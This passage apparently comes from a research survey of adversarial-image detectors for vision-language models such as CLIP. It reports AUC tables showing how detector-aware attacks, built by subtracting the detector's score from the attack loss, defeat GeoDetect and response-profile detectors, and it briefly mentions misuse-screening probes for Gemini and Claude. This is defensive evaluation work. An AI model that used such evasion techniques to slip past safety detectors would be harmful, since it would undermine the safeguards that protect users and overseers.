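L_main(x′) − 0.1 · score(x′)

where L_main is the original attack's loss and the score is the k-NN distance or LID. This attacker knew the model, the type of detector, the score and the way the defender sets the threshold, but not which benign images were in the defender's reference batch. It computed the score on a different batch. The table gives the AUC on the retrieval tasks for attacks on the image encoder.

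| Data set | Model | k-NN, unaware | k-NN, informed | LID, unaware | LID, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K | CLIP ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Flickr30K | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Flickr30K | ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Flickr30K | TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| COCO | CLIP ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| COCO | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
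| COCO | ALBEF | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| COCO | TCL | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

On Flickr30K, the AUC of GeoDetect's k-NN score fell to the level of guessing for two of the four models, and that of its LID score fell well below guessing for CLIP's vision transformer. These results contradict the conclusion by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues that GeoDetect still reliably separates attacked from benign images on every model. They do not give false positive rates alongside these AUCs, so an operator could not tell how many benign images the detector would reject at a useful detection rate.

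LID held up better on COCO, but the attack on it seems to have been weak. When the attacker targeted ALBEF's fused representation on Flickr30K, LID's AUC rose from 0.74 against the unaware attacker to 0.90 against the informed one, even though knowing about the detector should not make an attacker easier to catch. The informed tests on ALBEF and TCL also used smaller reference batches and fewer neighbours, which may explain some of the rise. Another likely cause is that the attack used a fixed weight of 0.1, with no search for a better value.

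Hiding the reference batch probably gives little protection, since Carlini and Wagner evaded the kernel-density detector without the defender's images. An attacker could average GeoDetect's score over many batches, so that the result would not depend on one chance neighbour like the point at (3, 1).

The second test used Bryniarski and colleagues' selective gradient descent, which alternates between the attacker's two goals. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues again describe GeoDetect as robust, in the same terms they used for the first test, so an independent group needs to confirm this conclusion.

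### Response profiles

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, also use CLIP's text encoder. Their detector computes the cosine similarity between each image and 70 general prompts in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The prompts stay the same whatever classes the user chooses. The detector condenses the 70 similarities, along with a few other measurements, into a response profile of 43 numbers.

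Of these, 28 describe the categories, with four statistics for each, such as the average and highest cosine. Others measure how much the cosines differ from those of benign images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast.

Another group checks whether prompts with similar meanings get similar cosines. The detector links each prompt to its nearest neighbours in the text encoder's space and adds up the squared differences between the cosines of linked prompts. If "a dog" and "a puppy" are linked and have cosines of 0.25 and 0.24, their link adds 0.0001 to the sum. If an attack lowers the second cosine to 0.15, the link adds 0.01, which is a hundred times as much.

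A small network then learns to tell the profiles of benign images from those of attacked ones, while CLIP stays unchanged. When the training and test attacks were the same, the AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 across three data sets and three CLIP-style models. Detectors trained only on PGD had AUCs of at least 0.90 on four other attacks: Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack, a version of FGSM with momentum, and a "flow" attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values. They transferred better than Metzen and colleagues' sub-network did on many pairs of attacks. However, all five attacks targeted the same class scores, and none was designed to evade the detector.

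With one model on CIFAR-10, the full profile caught 93% of PGD examples at a 5% false positive rate. The category statistics alone caught 74%, and adding the stability measurements, a form of prediction-consistency check, raised this to 88%. The stability measurements require the most computation, because the model must process four versions of every image. Detection took 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for GeoDetect's k-NN score.

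The highest class probability alone, a much simpler score, sometimes worked better than a profile detector. On Tiny-ImageNet with a ViT-B/32 encoder, it separated Carlini-Wagner examples from benign images with an AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.917 for a profile detector trained on that attack. On STL-10, it did much worse than the profile detector.

### Testing both detectors against informed attacks

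Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran detector-aware attacks on their own system and on the four geometric scores, making new adversarial examples for each. All the detectors used the same ViT-B/16 encoder. The table gives the AUC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, flow | STL-10, average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
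| KDE | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| LID | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Response profile | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The response profile did best in every comparison, but informed attacks weakened it considerably. On CIFAR-10, its AUC against unaware attackers was about 0.99 or higher for all three attacks. A detector with an AUC near 0.8 can still have a low detection rate, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's earlier verifier did.

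They do not specify the loss that these attacks minimised or how much the attacker knew about each detector, so the attacks' strength is hard to judge. Carlini and Wagner's rules for testing a detector require an attack objective built around that detector, which here would have to account for several parts of the response profile at once. If the attack handled some of those parts badly, 0.82 is too high.

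These results are the closest thing to an independent check of GeoDetect. Like GeoDetect's inventors, Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that an informed attacker greatly weakens the k-NN score, and their results for LID were worse than most of the inventors' results. But the pair had a competing detector to promote and tested different data sets, so this is not a replication. Their detector dates from October 2026, and so far only they have tested it against informed attacks.

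### Comparing embeddings of altered images

Other recent detectors for vision-language models resemble feature squeezing, but compare embeddings instead of class probabilities. Li and colleagues add a border around the image and treat it as attacked if the cosine similarity between the embeddings before and after is 0.8 or less. Their system then tries to repair the prediction. Under a PGD attack that targeted CLIP but not the border check, it raised CLIP's average accuracy from 0.0% to 39.7%, with almost no loss on benign images.

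*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) compares an image with ten altered copies, including crops, blurred versions and JPEG compressions, using a threshold set to flag 5% of benign images. If an image is flagged, the vision-language model describes each copy, and if the descriptions disagree, a language model combines what they have in common. A false alarm therefore uses extra computing time but doesn't lead to a refusal, which makes a 5% false positive rate easier to tolerate. An attacker who knows about the detector could still take the alterations into account when searching for an adversarial image. M-Attack, one of the attacks that Kadvil and colleagues use, already does this with crops, although it was not designed to evade their detector.

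CLIP can also detect attacks on other classifiers. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, use it to measure how closely an image matches prompts such as "An image with corrupted pixels". Across four classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, the AUC was at least 0.94 against FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, but between 0.63 and 0.86 against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, whose changes follow the edges in the image and look less like noise. None of the seven attacks tested was designed to evade the detector. Results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and "A noisy image" was almost useless.

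### Activation classifiers in deployed language models

Developers of language models also use detectors that read internal activations, but to catch harmful requests instead of altered images. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers that detect misuse from Gemini's activations, and reports that the findings informed the classifiers deployed with Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes similar probes for Claude, which work alongside larger classifiers to reduce the computation needed for screening.
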